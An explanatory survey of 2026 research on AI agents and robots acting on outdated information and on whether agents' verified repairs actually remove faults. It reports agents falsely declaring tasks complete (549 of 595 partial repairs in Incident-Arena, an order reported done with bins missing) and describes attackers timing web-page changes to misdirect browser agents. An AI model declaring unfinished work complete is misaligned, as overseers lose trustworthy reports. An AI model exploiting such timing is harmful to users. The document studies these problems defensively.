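The researchers changed a fact in every one of these runs. In ordinary use, the rate of such failures is the chance of a relevant change multiplied by the chance that the agent misses it, and EnvOS measures only the second. At the hypothetical rate of one change a minute, an agent that missed every change would act on stale information 18 per cent of the time after a 12-second delay, compared with 100 per cent in these runs.

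The second number also depends heavily on the task, since the same model scored 0 of 16 on one and 10 of 10 on the other. Each model attempted each version of a task once, and EnvOS gave it a short memo and its recent actions instead of the full history. An agent with a longer memory, or with instructions to confirm the location, might behave differently. Opus was able to do the clinic task, since it completed all three control runs in which an unrelated record changed.

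Longer tasks give a fact more time to change. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In some, a new email or chat message alters the task while the agent is working. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks, and one common error was overlooking information that arrived midway. The score also reflects many other difficulties, and stronger models have come out since.

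Stale information can also outlast a single task. *StateWise* (2026) found cases in real coding-agent runs where old operational records kept influencing actions despite conflicting evidence. To find which records affect a proposed action, its method removes or alters one and plans again. If the action changes, the agent must verify that record before acting.

### Deciding what to recheck

Rereading every fact before every action would be slow, and the first facts could change while the agent rereads the last. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) treats each recheck as a probe that uses up one of a limited number of steps. Its program, EnvProbe, scores every stored fact on its importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since the agent last confirmed it, and the agent's uncertainty about it. EnvProbe then rechecks the fact with the highest total if that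 total exceeds a threshold.

Song and Cai distinguish facts that change through the agent's own actions from facts that change independently. An agent that has just stopped a service can infer from its own history that the service is down, but it can tell little from that history about whether a colleague has closed a door or moved a box. In three simulated environments, an agent using EnvProbe had a more accurate picture of the world than one that never rechecked. The tests used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model.

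An agent's confidence is a doubtful guide to whether it is still safe to act on what it read. A model can be rightly confident about what it read and have no way to tell that the fact has since changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, asked models how confident they were in proposed database changes, and the answers separated safe actions from unsafe ones barely better than chance.

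### When someone else chooses the moment

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, but an attacker can time them. Security researchers call this weakness *time-of-check to time-of-use*. In the classic case, a program checks a file and an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same weakness in agents that use tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of 66 tasks, the agent had to read something and later act as if it had not changed. Rewording the user's request only reduced the number of GPT-4o's plans with this weakness from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into one tool cut the time between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the result of the check before acting. But this works only if ordinary code can make the decision in between.

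Web pages are especially prone to this problem because they keep changing after they load. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages where the layout shifted, a value such as a price changed, or a time limit expired. Agents handled layout shifts if they selected a button by its identity in the page's code, but not if they clicked a position on the screen. None reliably handled changed values or expired time limits.

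Someone who controls a page can exploit this by making an ordinary-looking update while the agent is reasoning, so that the agent's action has an unintended effect. The attacker doesn't need to break into the agent or give it hidden instructions. A repair agent that works through web dashboards could face the same risk if outsiders can change what those dashboards display.

A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added a program that monitors the page while the agent reasons and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. In one of the agents, this prevented every failure in 14 test cases, each repeated ten times. The program shortens the period in which a change can go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. At the hypothetical rate of one random change a minute, the chance of a change in that period falls from 15 to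 0.2 per cent. An attacker would also find it harder to time a change to fall within the shorter period. But harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can also cause the program to cancel actions.

### Which changes should stop an action

If an agent cancels its action after every change, it may get nothing done on a busy system. Zheng and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that invalidate an action from changes that leave it safe. In their example, an agent is about to put a validated copy of some data into use. If the copy later fails validation, the agent must not use it. If someone only updates an audit field in the copy's record, the copy is as safe to use as before. Both changes raise the record's version number from 17 to 18, so the agent can't tell them apart by that number alone.

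A *version check* blocks the action whenever the version number has changed. A *fact check* tests the conditions that make the action safe, such as that the copy is still valid, that nobody has put it into use, and that company policy still allows it. The researchers compared the two in ShiftGuard, a set of 16 operations on a real database. Several are typical repairs, such as restarting a failed job, adding capacity to an overloaded one or undoing a bad software release.

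In the main test, a second program changed the data just before a scripted agent's action took effect. With no check, the agent did something unsafe in 45.5 per cent of attempts.

| Check at the moment of action | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe actions, listed conditions | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
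| Do the listed conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

*From Zheng and colleagues. The version number in the second row is the one the software recorded when the agent read the data.*

The fact check was the most precise as long as its list of conditions was complete. The researchers then tested five hazards the lists left out, such as an approval expiring or another job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. The fact check missed all five. The version check caught three because they changed the record itself, but missed the two that happened elsewhere in the database.

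Adding the missing condition to the list isn't always enough. When the researchers had the database check whether any job was using the file, it still deleted the file if a job started using it at the same moment, so they had to make the two programs take turns.

The check and the action must also happen in a single step. When the software checked the data and wrote the update in separate steps, and the data changed in between, 45.5 per cent of attempts were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the data changed at random times instead, at most 0.2 per cent were unsafe, because the gap between the two steps was so short.

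The software should keep track of which version of a record the agent read, rather than rely on the model to report it. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods with proposals from three small language models. When the software checked for changes using the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe action. When it used the number it had recorded itself, none did. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. If it wrote 18 after reading version 17, and another program then changed the record to version 18, the check passed even though the agent had never seen the change.

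A blocked agent may try again. When no retry was safe, the models tested retried 48.2 per cent of the time if the software reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6 per cent when the software supplied current data, to 5.2 per cent when it also reported that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when it named the condition. The models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may retry less often.

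*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to choose between several responses. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. If the customer's display name changes, the software updates the name and keeps the refund. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can go ahead unchanged. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent must reconsider. If the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund, the software blocks it.

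In the scripted tests, a version check forced a new plan after each of the 84,000 safe changes, while rechecking only the relevant conditions forced none. The changes were repetitions of six cases, and the tests did not use a language model. Developers wrote the conditions by hand. For an unfamiliar fault, somebody would first have to work out what the repair depends on, and a deployment shift could make an existing list of conditions incomplete.

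### Choosing when to look at the screen

An agent that checks the screen only just before acting can detect a change late. If the screen changes one second into a minute of reasoning, the agent wastes the other 59 seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes NightWatch, a system that adds a small, fast model to monitor the screen continuously. NightWatch interrupts the main agent's reasoning when a new page, dialog or error appears, cancels an action if its target has gone, and wakes the agent when a page has finished loading.

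In one test, an agent had to acknowledge alarms on a server dashboard. About one second after it began reasoning about a failed server, another server turned red. NightWatch stopped the reasoning and showed the agent the new screen. The agent then acknowledged the second alarm and completed the task.

On 100 desktop tasks with mostly static screens, NightWatch reduced the share of steps with a stale action from 17.4 to 8.3 per cent, with little effect on the success rate. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent with a large model, but not with a smaller one. The gain is uncertain because the success rate varied by four or five percentage points between repeated runs.

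A simpler method, which compared the pixels around the target just before each click, lowered the large model's success on changing pages to 33.3 per cent. The method did worst on live dashboards and brief notifications, because it couldn't tell a routine refresh from a change that made the click wrong. NightWatch is also limited when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because every action is then out of date by the time it is ready.

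### What carries over to a robot

The tests described so far all took place in software, in databases, web pages and simulated offices. Their percentages don't directly measure how often a robot would act on stale information. But a robot's planner also needs time to think, so the world can change between its observation and its action, and looking again just before acting is useful there too.

The best software remedy is for the database to test a condition and make a change as a single step. A robot can only partly do this, because its movements take seconds and the conditions must hold until each movement ends. An aisle that was clear when the warehouse robot entered may be blocked by the time the robot is halfway along. The floor also has no version number, so the robot has to detect changes with its sensors.

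A robot's own movement also makes its information stale. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that saves time by reusing its model's earlier analysis of the scene. As soon as the robot moves, that analysis no longer matches the new camera image.

Simulated tests can hide this problem entirely. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that some simulators pause while the model computes its response, so a good score doesn't show that the model would respond in time. Developers also rarely specify what the robot should do while it waits for the model, for example whether it should hold still, continue its last movement or retreat to a safe place.

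Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, keeps the simulation running while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interprets a sign or a delivery request. Meanwhile, a robot drives through corridors among pedestrians. In live runs on a robot's onboard computer, the model's reasoning took 26 to 92 seconds on average, depending on the task and the computer's other work. At the invented rate of one relevant change a minute, the chance of a change during those delays would be 36 to 79 per cent.

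Answering immediately would avoid the delay but cause more mistakes. Without reasoning, the model made a wrong decision in 25 per cent of the missions with signs, compared with 1 per cent after full reasoning. Iqbal therefore lets the robot follow its old plan while the model reasons, but only until a deadline. The deadline, which depends on the robot's stopping distance, is the last moment at which it can brake without coming too close to a wall or a pedestrian's predicted position. If the model answers in time, the robot checks the new route against the same walls and predictions before adopting it.

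The robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23 per cent of the missions replayed with recorded answers and 32 per cent of the live ones, pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. Iqbal programmed the pedestrians never to give way, so real people would probably collide with it less often. A stopped robot can still be in someone's path, so the software practice of cancelling an action when in doubt does not make the robot safe.

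## Can robot planners revise a plan when goals change or actions fail?

After a planner detects a change, it has to revise the plan. Suppose two warehouse robots are collecting 12 bins for an order. Five bins have reached the packing station, and robot 41 is carrying the sixth, when a worker asks for an urgent bin from another aisle. The planner has to track which bins have arrived, or it will send a robot for them again. It also has to determine which remaining steps still make sense and which robot is free and able to reach the urgent bin. After the urgent delivery, it has to return to the seven bins still missing.

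*CIRRA* (2026), which tests a planner on a humanoid robot, warns that stopping a movement at the wrong moment can make the robot drop what it is holding. *CIRRA* therefore labels each skill as one that can stop immediately, only at a safe point, or not at all. The planner can interrupt the current job for a new request, make the request wait, or combine the two jobs to save a trip.

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) argues that returning to a suspended task should be tested separately, because the robot has to continue from wherever the inserted task left it. If robot 41 put down the sixth bin to fetch the urgent one, it can't carry out the old plan's next step, "carry the bin to packing", until it goes back and picks up the sixth bin.

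### Planning once or after every step

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *AEROS*, compared making a single plan at the start with replanning after every step. Their simulated robot arm prepared dumplings, and one step of the task failed 30 per cent of the time. The arm completed 70 of 100 trials with the single plan and all 100 with replanning.

The setting is simple enough to predict the result with arithmetic. The task has four steps, one of them unreliable, and a plan made only once fails whenever that step fails. A planner that checks again finds the step still undone and orders it again. At a success rate of 70 per cent, the unreliable step takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 attempts on average. With the other three steps, a trial should take about 4.43 steps, and Qin and colleagues measured 4.4. The planner was a fixed set of rules, not a language model, and the arm could simply repeat a failed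 step.

Much of the benefit came from retrying failed steps. Across three tasks, a program that ran a fixed sequence without retries succeeded in 57 to 73 per cent of trials, and adding retries raised this to 90 to 95 per cent. Replanning accounted for only the last 5 to 10 percentage points.

If someone has moved an object or changed the goal, the planner must decide how much of the old plan to keep, because retrying is not enough. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) compared replanning from scratch with keeping the steps that were still valid and adding new steps to reconnect to them. Both methods did well on easy tasks, but keeping valid steps worked better on hard ones.

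### Longer missions with several robots

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on missions that need between 10 and 90 successful actions. Its 12 families of simulated scenarios include warehouse sorting, laundry, coffee-making and deliveries, with one to three robots.

The agent works entirely in text. It receives the user's instructions, each robot's status and reports of what happened. It can then give an action such as "take" or "put" to one or more robots, reply to the user, or wait. The other robots keep working while the agent handles the next event, and a busy robot accepts only a command to cancel. The agent gets no list of outstanding goals, so it has to infer them from the conversation.

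Bernat and colleagues wrote 99 missions. Each has an undisturbed, or *clean*, version and one to four of these disturbed versions:

- The user changes a rule, a preference or an assignment.
- Actions fail, or the robots overlook objects.
- The user interrupts a job, which the agent must later resume.
- Several of these disturbances occur in the same mission.

Each version has three wordings, for a total of 1,254 episodes. The clean and disturbed versions start from the same scene, so a difference in results should mostly reflect the disturbance.

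However, agents do not all face the same number of failures. A planned failure occurs only if the agent reaches the right stage and uses a matching skill, so an agent that gets stuck early never encounters it. *DiMuRe* (2026) disturbs a robot's task in nine ways, such as bumping or tipping over an object. It counts every scheduled case in the success rate, including those where the disturbance never happened, and also reports those cases separately.

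### Conditional robustness

To measure how well an agent withstands a disturbance, Bernat and colleagues use *conditional robustness*, the share of its clean successes that it keeps:

conditional robustness = missions completed in both versions ÷ missions completed in the clean version

Conditional robustness can mislead unless it is reported with the success rate on clean missions. Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 clean missions and still completes 48 of those 80 when disturbed, so its conditional robustness is 60 per cent. Agent B completes only 10 clean missions and 8 of those when disturbed, for a score of 80 per cent. B scores higher even though A completes far more missions under disturbance, and B's 10 missions may be the easiest ones.

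Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team had trained on similar missions, kept a larger share of its successes than two frontier models did when interruptions were added. It still completed fewer interrupted missions than one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Chance can also lower this measure. If an agent completes each mission 75 per cent of the time, with or without a disturbance, its conditional robustness will be about 75 per cent even though the disturbance did no harm. Running each mission twice without a disturbance would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

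### Dropping a job and picking it up again

The two frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, attempted 215 of the episodes. Even the stronger model failed a substantial share of the episodes without disturbances, and disturbances lowered both models' success further. Gemini kept more of its disturbance-free successes when actions failed than when the user interrupted a job.

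Bernat and colleagues also compared missions for one robot with missions for several, and checked what happened to interrupted jobs in the multi-robot missions.

| Model | Clean missions, one robot | Clean missions, several robots | Interrupted jobs resumed and completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 74.3% | 12 of 21 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on similar missions | 67.6% | 11.4% | 0 of 12 |
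| gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 0% | none |

*From Bernat and colleagues. The clean columns cover 34 and 35 missions.*

The trained Qwen model nearly matched GPT-6.1 Sol on missions with one robot but performed much worse than it on missions with several, so testing only single-robot missions would have missed this weakness.

During interruptions, GPT-6.1 Sol never wrongly cancelled or reassigned a robot, while Qwen did so in 22 of 27 decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol was good at switching to the new job but finished the old one in only 12 of 21 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 76 per cent. Some of the old jobs may also have failed for other reasons after the agent resumed them.

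More than 60 per cent of the failed missions ended because the agent replied in text when it should have acted, or stopped making progress. In the warehouse, the agent might report the order complete when seven bins are still missing. But about a fifth of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures were answers that the benchmark's grader rejected, so not every failure was a planning failure.

An agent needs information from much earlier in the mission to keep track of unfinished work. When gpt-oss-20b was given only the last eight messages, its success on clean episodes fell from 5.7 to 1.0 per cent. An accurate list of finished and remaining goals improved its results, but when a second copy of the model wrote the notes, the agent did worse than with the raw history. If the notes left out a goal, the copy choosing the actions could not recover it.

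Longer missions were also harder for the trained Qwen model.

| Successful actions needed | 10–15 | 16–30 | 31–45 | 46–65 | 66–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 72.7% | 39.3% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 21.9% |

*Trained Qwen3-4B on clean and disturbed episodes together, from Bernat and colleagues.*

The decline could come from a small chance of error at each action, so it does not prove that the model loses track of long missions. An agent that gets each action right 97.5 per cent of the time would complete 74 per cent of 12-action missions but only 14 per cent of 78-action missions.

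Training helped a great deal, though less when the scenario was new. Before training, the model completed at most 2.4 per cent of missions of any length. After training, it completed 38 per cent of missions of a familiar kind and 24 per cent in an unseen packaging scenario.

### Training on recoveries

Qwen's training examples for MAGMA-Bench included interruptions and changed instructions, but no failed actions. In *From Failures to Supervision*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a system called DynamicEnvPlan to train a similar small model on recoveries from failure.

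In DynamicEnvPlan, GPT-5.4 proposes each step of a simulated household task. A second component interferes, for example by closing a cabinet, moving an object or making an action fail. A third component, which can read the simulator's true state, replaces bad proposals with correct ones. DynamicEnvPlan trains a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, first on ordinary runs and then on successful runs with disturbances, and tests it without the third component.

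| Model | Disturbed tasks completed | Recovery from invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 7 of 21 | 17% |
| After ordinary runs | 10 of 21 | 47% |
| After ordinary and disturbed runs | 16 of 21 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 21 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 21 | 33% |

*From Yuan and colleagues. A recovery counts only if the model soon acts successfully and goes on to complete the task.*

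The trained model completed as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, and was less likely to repeat an invalid action, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on safety. The order of the two training stages also mattered. Training only on disturbed runs collected from the untrained model led to just 19 per cent test success, probably because those runs contained few successful recoveries to learn from.

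Small differences mean little with only 21 tasks, and the same trained model completed 16 in one run and 14 in another. It completed none when the researchers removed its record of recent observations, actions and results, so recovery depends on that record.

The test disturbances came from the same program as the training disturbances, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program. On new tasks in new scenes, it succeeded in one of three cases. FailBench reports the same problem in robot failure detectors, where special training improved results on familiar recordings but not on others.

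### When the agent has to see the failure

MAGMA-Bench leaves out vision and motor control. The agent is told in text that a grasp has failed, whereas a real robot may have to work this out from a camera image. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes images in its 870 simulated household tasks, which have instructions such as "clean the dishware that needs cleaning". After each action, the agent receives images and a message that the action has ended, but it is not told whether the action worked.

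Of the tasks, 180 include a planned disruption, such as an object slipping from the gripper or a container closing again after the robot has opened it. Each has a matching version without the disruption. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 72.8 per cent of the tasks without the disruption and 59.6 per cent of those with it. In runs where the disruption occurred, Astra completed 70.8 per cent of the tasks. This figure is higher because it excludes runs in which the agent got stuck before triggering the disruption, which can also happen in MAGMA-Bench.

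Astra completed 42.1 per cent of the 870 tasks. People using the same controls completed 95.4 per cent, so the tasks are possible with the information provided.

The models had major difficulty judging whether an action had worked. When Wei and colleagues told them whether their last action had succeeded, success rates rose by 6.8 points for Astra and by up to 12.4 points for the others. Telling them the true state of every visible object added at most 3.6 points. Without this help, agents often stopped too early or got stuck. In about a third of failed episodes, they made the same request at least three times in a row.

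The researchers then built an agent that keeps a record of what it has seen, compares images from before and after each action, and limits repeated attempts. This raised the success rate of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by 18.8 points, and Astra's by 4.8. Without the limit on attempts, the agent became so cautious that it used up its allowance of actions in 56 per cent of episodes.

SCOPER still leaves out most of the difficulty of movement, because its simulator carries out every action perfectly unless the researchers inject a failure. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes both vision and control. Its agents write code that moves a simulated robot through tasks such as taking apart an interlocking puzzle, where an early mistake can limit later options.

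### The cost of replanning too often

The AEROS planner could make a new plan after every step because each plan took less than a millisecond. A language model takes seconds, and its delay grows during a mission because each request includes the task, the history so far, any failures and messages from other robots. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulated navigation.

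| Robots | Tokens per request | Seconds per plan | Seconds after shortening the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,847 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 12,847 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 38,924 | 29.7 | 11.2 |

*From Liu and colleagues. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads.*

If relevant changes occurred at a rate of one a minute, the chance that a new plan was based on outdated information would rise from 4 per cent with one robot to 39 per cent with eight.

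Success rates can hide these delays. In three simulated tests, an agent with no limits on replanning completed every task but missed its deadline on 85.5, 100 and 100 per cent of its planning requests. The deadlines were 2.5 seconds in two tests and 0.25 seconds in the third. Late plans evidently didn't prevent success in these tests, but they might when a robot is moving among people.

Delays can also cause further delays. While the model plans, the robot drifts further from its old plan, which triggers another request with a longer history. Frequent replanning can also make a robot switch back and forth between plans. A warehouse robot might turn towards aisle B because a pallet blocks aisle A, then turn back when a person steps into B, without getting through either aisle.

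Liu and colleagues' controller, BRACE, uses two rules to prevent this. It requires a minimum number of steps between planning requests, and it keeps each new plan for a minimum number of steps. BRACE can relax both rules after repeated failures so that the robot doesn't stick to a plan that isn't working.

BRACE also shortens each request. It keeps the task description at the beginning and the recent events at the end, and uses a small trained program to select the most useful parts of the rest. With eight robots, shortening requests this way lowered the success rate from 80 to 79 per cent, while deleting text at random lowered it to 65. In the three tests with deadlines, BRACE reduced the share of late plans to 4.7, 50 and 4.7 per cent.

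More replanning did not always help. In an easy navigation test, an agent that never replanned and one that replanned an average of 4.5 times per run both succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time. In a harder task with simulated robot arms, neither a fixed plan nor unlimited replanning ever succeeded, but BRACE succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

### Trials on physical robots

Few of these experiments used a physical robot. Liu and colleagues tested BRACE on a real arm, and it helped in two tasks, though most attempts with BRACE still failed. When picking up fruit, the arm succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts with a single plan, 24 per cent with unlimited replanning and 40 per cent with BRACE, which made about half as many new plans as unlimited replanning. In a pushing task, the rates were 0, 12 and 32 per cent.

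Another way to reduce delay is to have a fast program monitor the scene and call the planner only when something relevant happens. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol write such a program for each action, with a small vision-language model to interpret the camera images. For example, the program might stop the robot if a person comes within 30 centimetres. On a real arm, each check took 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for a decision by GPT-6.1 Sol, so the robot could stop first and replan afterwards.

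The robot arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person either blocked its path or temporarily took the object away. It succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with a language model and the watching program, in 5 with the same language model but no watching program, and in 1 without a language model. Touching the person counted as a failure. When nobody interfered, each of the three methods succeeded in 12 or 13 of 20 trials.

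Both disturbances ended when the person moved aside or put the object back, so waiting was often enough. The trials therefore tested whether the robot could stop in time more than whether it could make a new plan. In simulation, where some disturbances required a new plan, the gains were smaller. With the best of four robot controllers, the watching program raised success from 33 to 50 per cent when a person blocked the robot's route, and from 29 to 40 per cent when a person changed something such as a refrigerator door. When a person moved an object that the robot needed, success rose only from 24 to 26 per cent.

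## Does a repair that restores normal behaviour remove the fault?

A repair that restores normal behaviour often leaves the fault in place. Passing every test shows only that the system works under the tested conditions, and a fault can remain without affecting any of the tests. RoboDx can measure how often this happens, because Dan injected the faults and can check whether each one is still in the repaired code.

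### What verified repairs leave behind

In RoboDx's repair track, unlike its diagnosis track, the agent can read and edit the robot's code. It also gets a simulator, some of the tests and a report of the symptoms, for example that the robot "leaves the planned route and ends far from the goal". For a repair to count as verified, the robot must pass all 21 hidden scenarios and the code must pass every unit test (a short check of one piece of a program). The robot must also follow the same path, to within 2 centimetres, when the simulator shifts and rotates its whole world. Unit tests alone would have been a weak check, because the unrepaired code passed them on 35 of 94 tasks.

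Claude Opus 5.5 produced verified repairs on 98 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, including 49 of the 50 two-fault tasks in the main analysis. Only 17 of those 49 repairs removed both faults.

| Model | Verified, all 100 tasks | Verified, 50 two-fault tasks | Both faults removed | Both lines restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 49 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT 6.1 | 97 | 49 | 25 | 11 |
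| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 48 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 43 | 23 | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71 | 27 | 9 | not reported |

*Number of tasks, from Dan. The last two columns count only verified repairs of two-fault tasks.*

A fault counts as removed if the faulty text is gone, even if the agent didn't restore the original value. This explains why Opus appears to do worse than GPT 6.1 and Sonnet. Those two models often chose a new value, rather than the original, for a setting that controls how much the robot relies on its gyroscope, a sensor that measures turning. Opus restored both original lines slightly more often than either of them.

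The 50 tasks reuse a small number of fault combinations, so the rates are very uncertain. Opus's rate was 17 out of 49 (35 per cent), with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 66 per cent.

### The missing speed cap

One of Opus's repairs was on the task described earlier, where a low heading gain made the robot turn sluggishly and a missing cap let it take turns at full speed. Opus raised the gain from 0.2 back to 2.0 but did not restore the cap. The robot then passed every check.

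The missing cap is a fault that no test of the repaired robot reveals. But if the gain fell to 0.2 again, the robot would fail 16 of the 21 scenarios, compared with 6 if the cap were in place. This is an inference from the design of the task, since Dan did not test how robots fare after repair. A smaller drop in the gain might do no harm.

Engineers may lower a gain to stop a robot swaying under a tall load. If the robot then left its route, the next investigator would probably notice the recent change and reverse it. Every test would pass again, but the cap would still be missing.

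Another of RoboDx's quiet faults makes the software give too little weight to the compass. The robot drives correctly unless its gyroscope is also faulty. On a real robot, the gyroscope could deteriorate long after the repair. As Dan points out, speed caps, timeouts and safety stops do nothing until something else fails, so tests of a healthy robot can easily miss their absence.

### Is a leftover fault the agent's mistake?

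Opus left 32 injected edits in the code, all of them quiet faults. Eighteen of them changed a constant whose correct value the documentation does not state, such as how often the software processes messages, so an agent that finds the wrong value in a settings file has nothing to compare it with. Across all five models, each tested with two sets of tools, the wrong values of these constants remained in 174 of 175 cases, so a more capable model may not do better.

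When the documentation did state the correct form of every quiet fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 verified repairs. Judging from the counts for each type of edit, the other five all failed to restore the speed cap. No model restored the cap in any of the 38 verified repairs of tasks where it was missing. The documentation gives the robot's rated speed, but comparing the robot's top speed with that rating would not reveal the missing cap, because a later line of code limits the final command and keeps the robot within its rating.

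The instructions asked for "minimal, root-cause fixes", which may also have discouraged thorough repairs. When Dan deleted that sentence, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 verified repairs. But the improvement came from repairs that set the gyroscope weight to a new value. The number of repairs that restored both original lines stayed at 14.

The tools don't seem to be the reason faults remained, either. On 20 of the two-fault tasks, Opus also worked with an ordinary command line, where it could write its own tests. It removed both faults on 8 of them, compared with 6 in the original run. On the other 12, the faulty line had appeared in the output of Opus's commands, but none of its later commands dealt with that line.

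The result of 17 out of 49 shows that an almost perfect pass rate can hide many remaining faults. It is not an estimate of how often real repairs leave a fault behind, because Dan added the undocumented constants after seeing agents leave faults in earlier tasks, and those constants account for more than half of the faults Opus left.

### Bugs from real robot projects

Injected faults may differ from the mistakes programmers make, so Dan also tested four models on 97 tasks based on bugs that developers had fixed in three open-source projects. These were the autopilot ArduPilot and two Robot Operating System packages, Nav2 and tf2. The agent received a description of the problem and the code from just before the fix. Its repair had to pass the tests from the developers' fix, which it could not see.

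Opus passed 88 tasks, GPT 6.1 and Sonnet passed 85 each, and Haiku passed 74. Some repairs apparently failed only because the test machine was overloaded, and a second grading raised the totals to 91 for Opus, 93 for GPT 6.1, 92 for Sonnet and 81 for Haiku.

These scores can't show whether the repairs removed every fault, because only the reported bug is known. The tasks may also be easier than real repairs, because the agents could edit only the directories that the original fix changed, although lifting this restriction on a sample of tasks made little difference. The fixes are also public, so the models may have seen some in training.

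A stricter check may give a much lower repair rate. Dan cites another benchmark, RoboBugBench, in which language models repaired 24 to 36 per cent of 33 real navigation defects, as measured by the robot's behaviour in a physics simulator. The bugs are also different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the check.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

In SREGym, the agent submits a diagnosis before it finishes the repair, and nobody tells it whether the diagnosis is right. Clark and colleagues could therefore compare repairs that followed correct diagnoses with those that followed wrong ones. A repair succeeds if it resolves the injected fault and the system returns to a healthy state.

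| Agent and model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 / 77 | 62 / 44 | 30 / 35 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 / 86 | 54 / 60 | 20 / 30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76 / 78 | 35 / 39 | 16 / 26 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68 / 70 | 22 / 25 | 32 / 36 |

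*Percentages, without noise / with noise, from Clark and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their overall success rates.*

A successful repair is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault. Repairs succeeded 68 to 89 per cent of the time after a correct diagnosis, but also 22 to 62 per cent of the time after a wrong one. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code repaired the system in 74.4 per cent of runs without noise but diagnosed the fault in only 38.5 per cent. The higher success rate after correct diagnoses doesn't prove that a correct diagnosis helps, since an easy problem is easier both to diagnose and to repair.

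Clark and colleagues found two common ways for an agent to succeed after a wrong diagnosis, one of which is to recognise a symptom and apply a familiar remedy without knowing the cause. Something similar happened in the metastable failures, where a bad setting and a hidden resource limit together kept a site overloaded. Agents sometimes restored the site by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the excess traffic. The limit probably remained, unnoticed like the missing speed cap.

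The other way an agent can succeed after a wrong diagnosis is to drop it when the failure persists and test another. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. The agent may understand the fault by the end, so its success need not be luck, but the benchmark scores only the diagnosis it submitted earlier.

Repeated attempts take time, and they work only if the agent can tell whether the failure has gone. With noise, the same agent averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and often ran out of time. Its success rate after a wrong diagnosis fell from 62 to 44 per cent.

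### Repairs that clear only the symptom

A weak check can count a repair as successful when the fault is still there. ITBench, one of the older benchmarks from which SREGym took problems, treats a problem as solved once its alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a simple program that keeps restarting services, without diagnosing or removing the defect, can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems.

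Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *Incident-Arena*. After the agent finished, customer traffic continued, and the grader restarted the affected service or repeated the event that had triggered the failure. They tested ten models on 20 tasks, injecting faults into three business applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent.

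Of the 1,948 failed runs, 782 included a change that was in place when the agent finished but was gone after the restart or the next trigger. This can happen when an agent changes a setting in a running program but not in the file the program loads at start-up.

Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. Just 15 of those runs passed, but the agent declared the work complete in 549.

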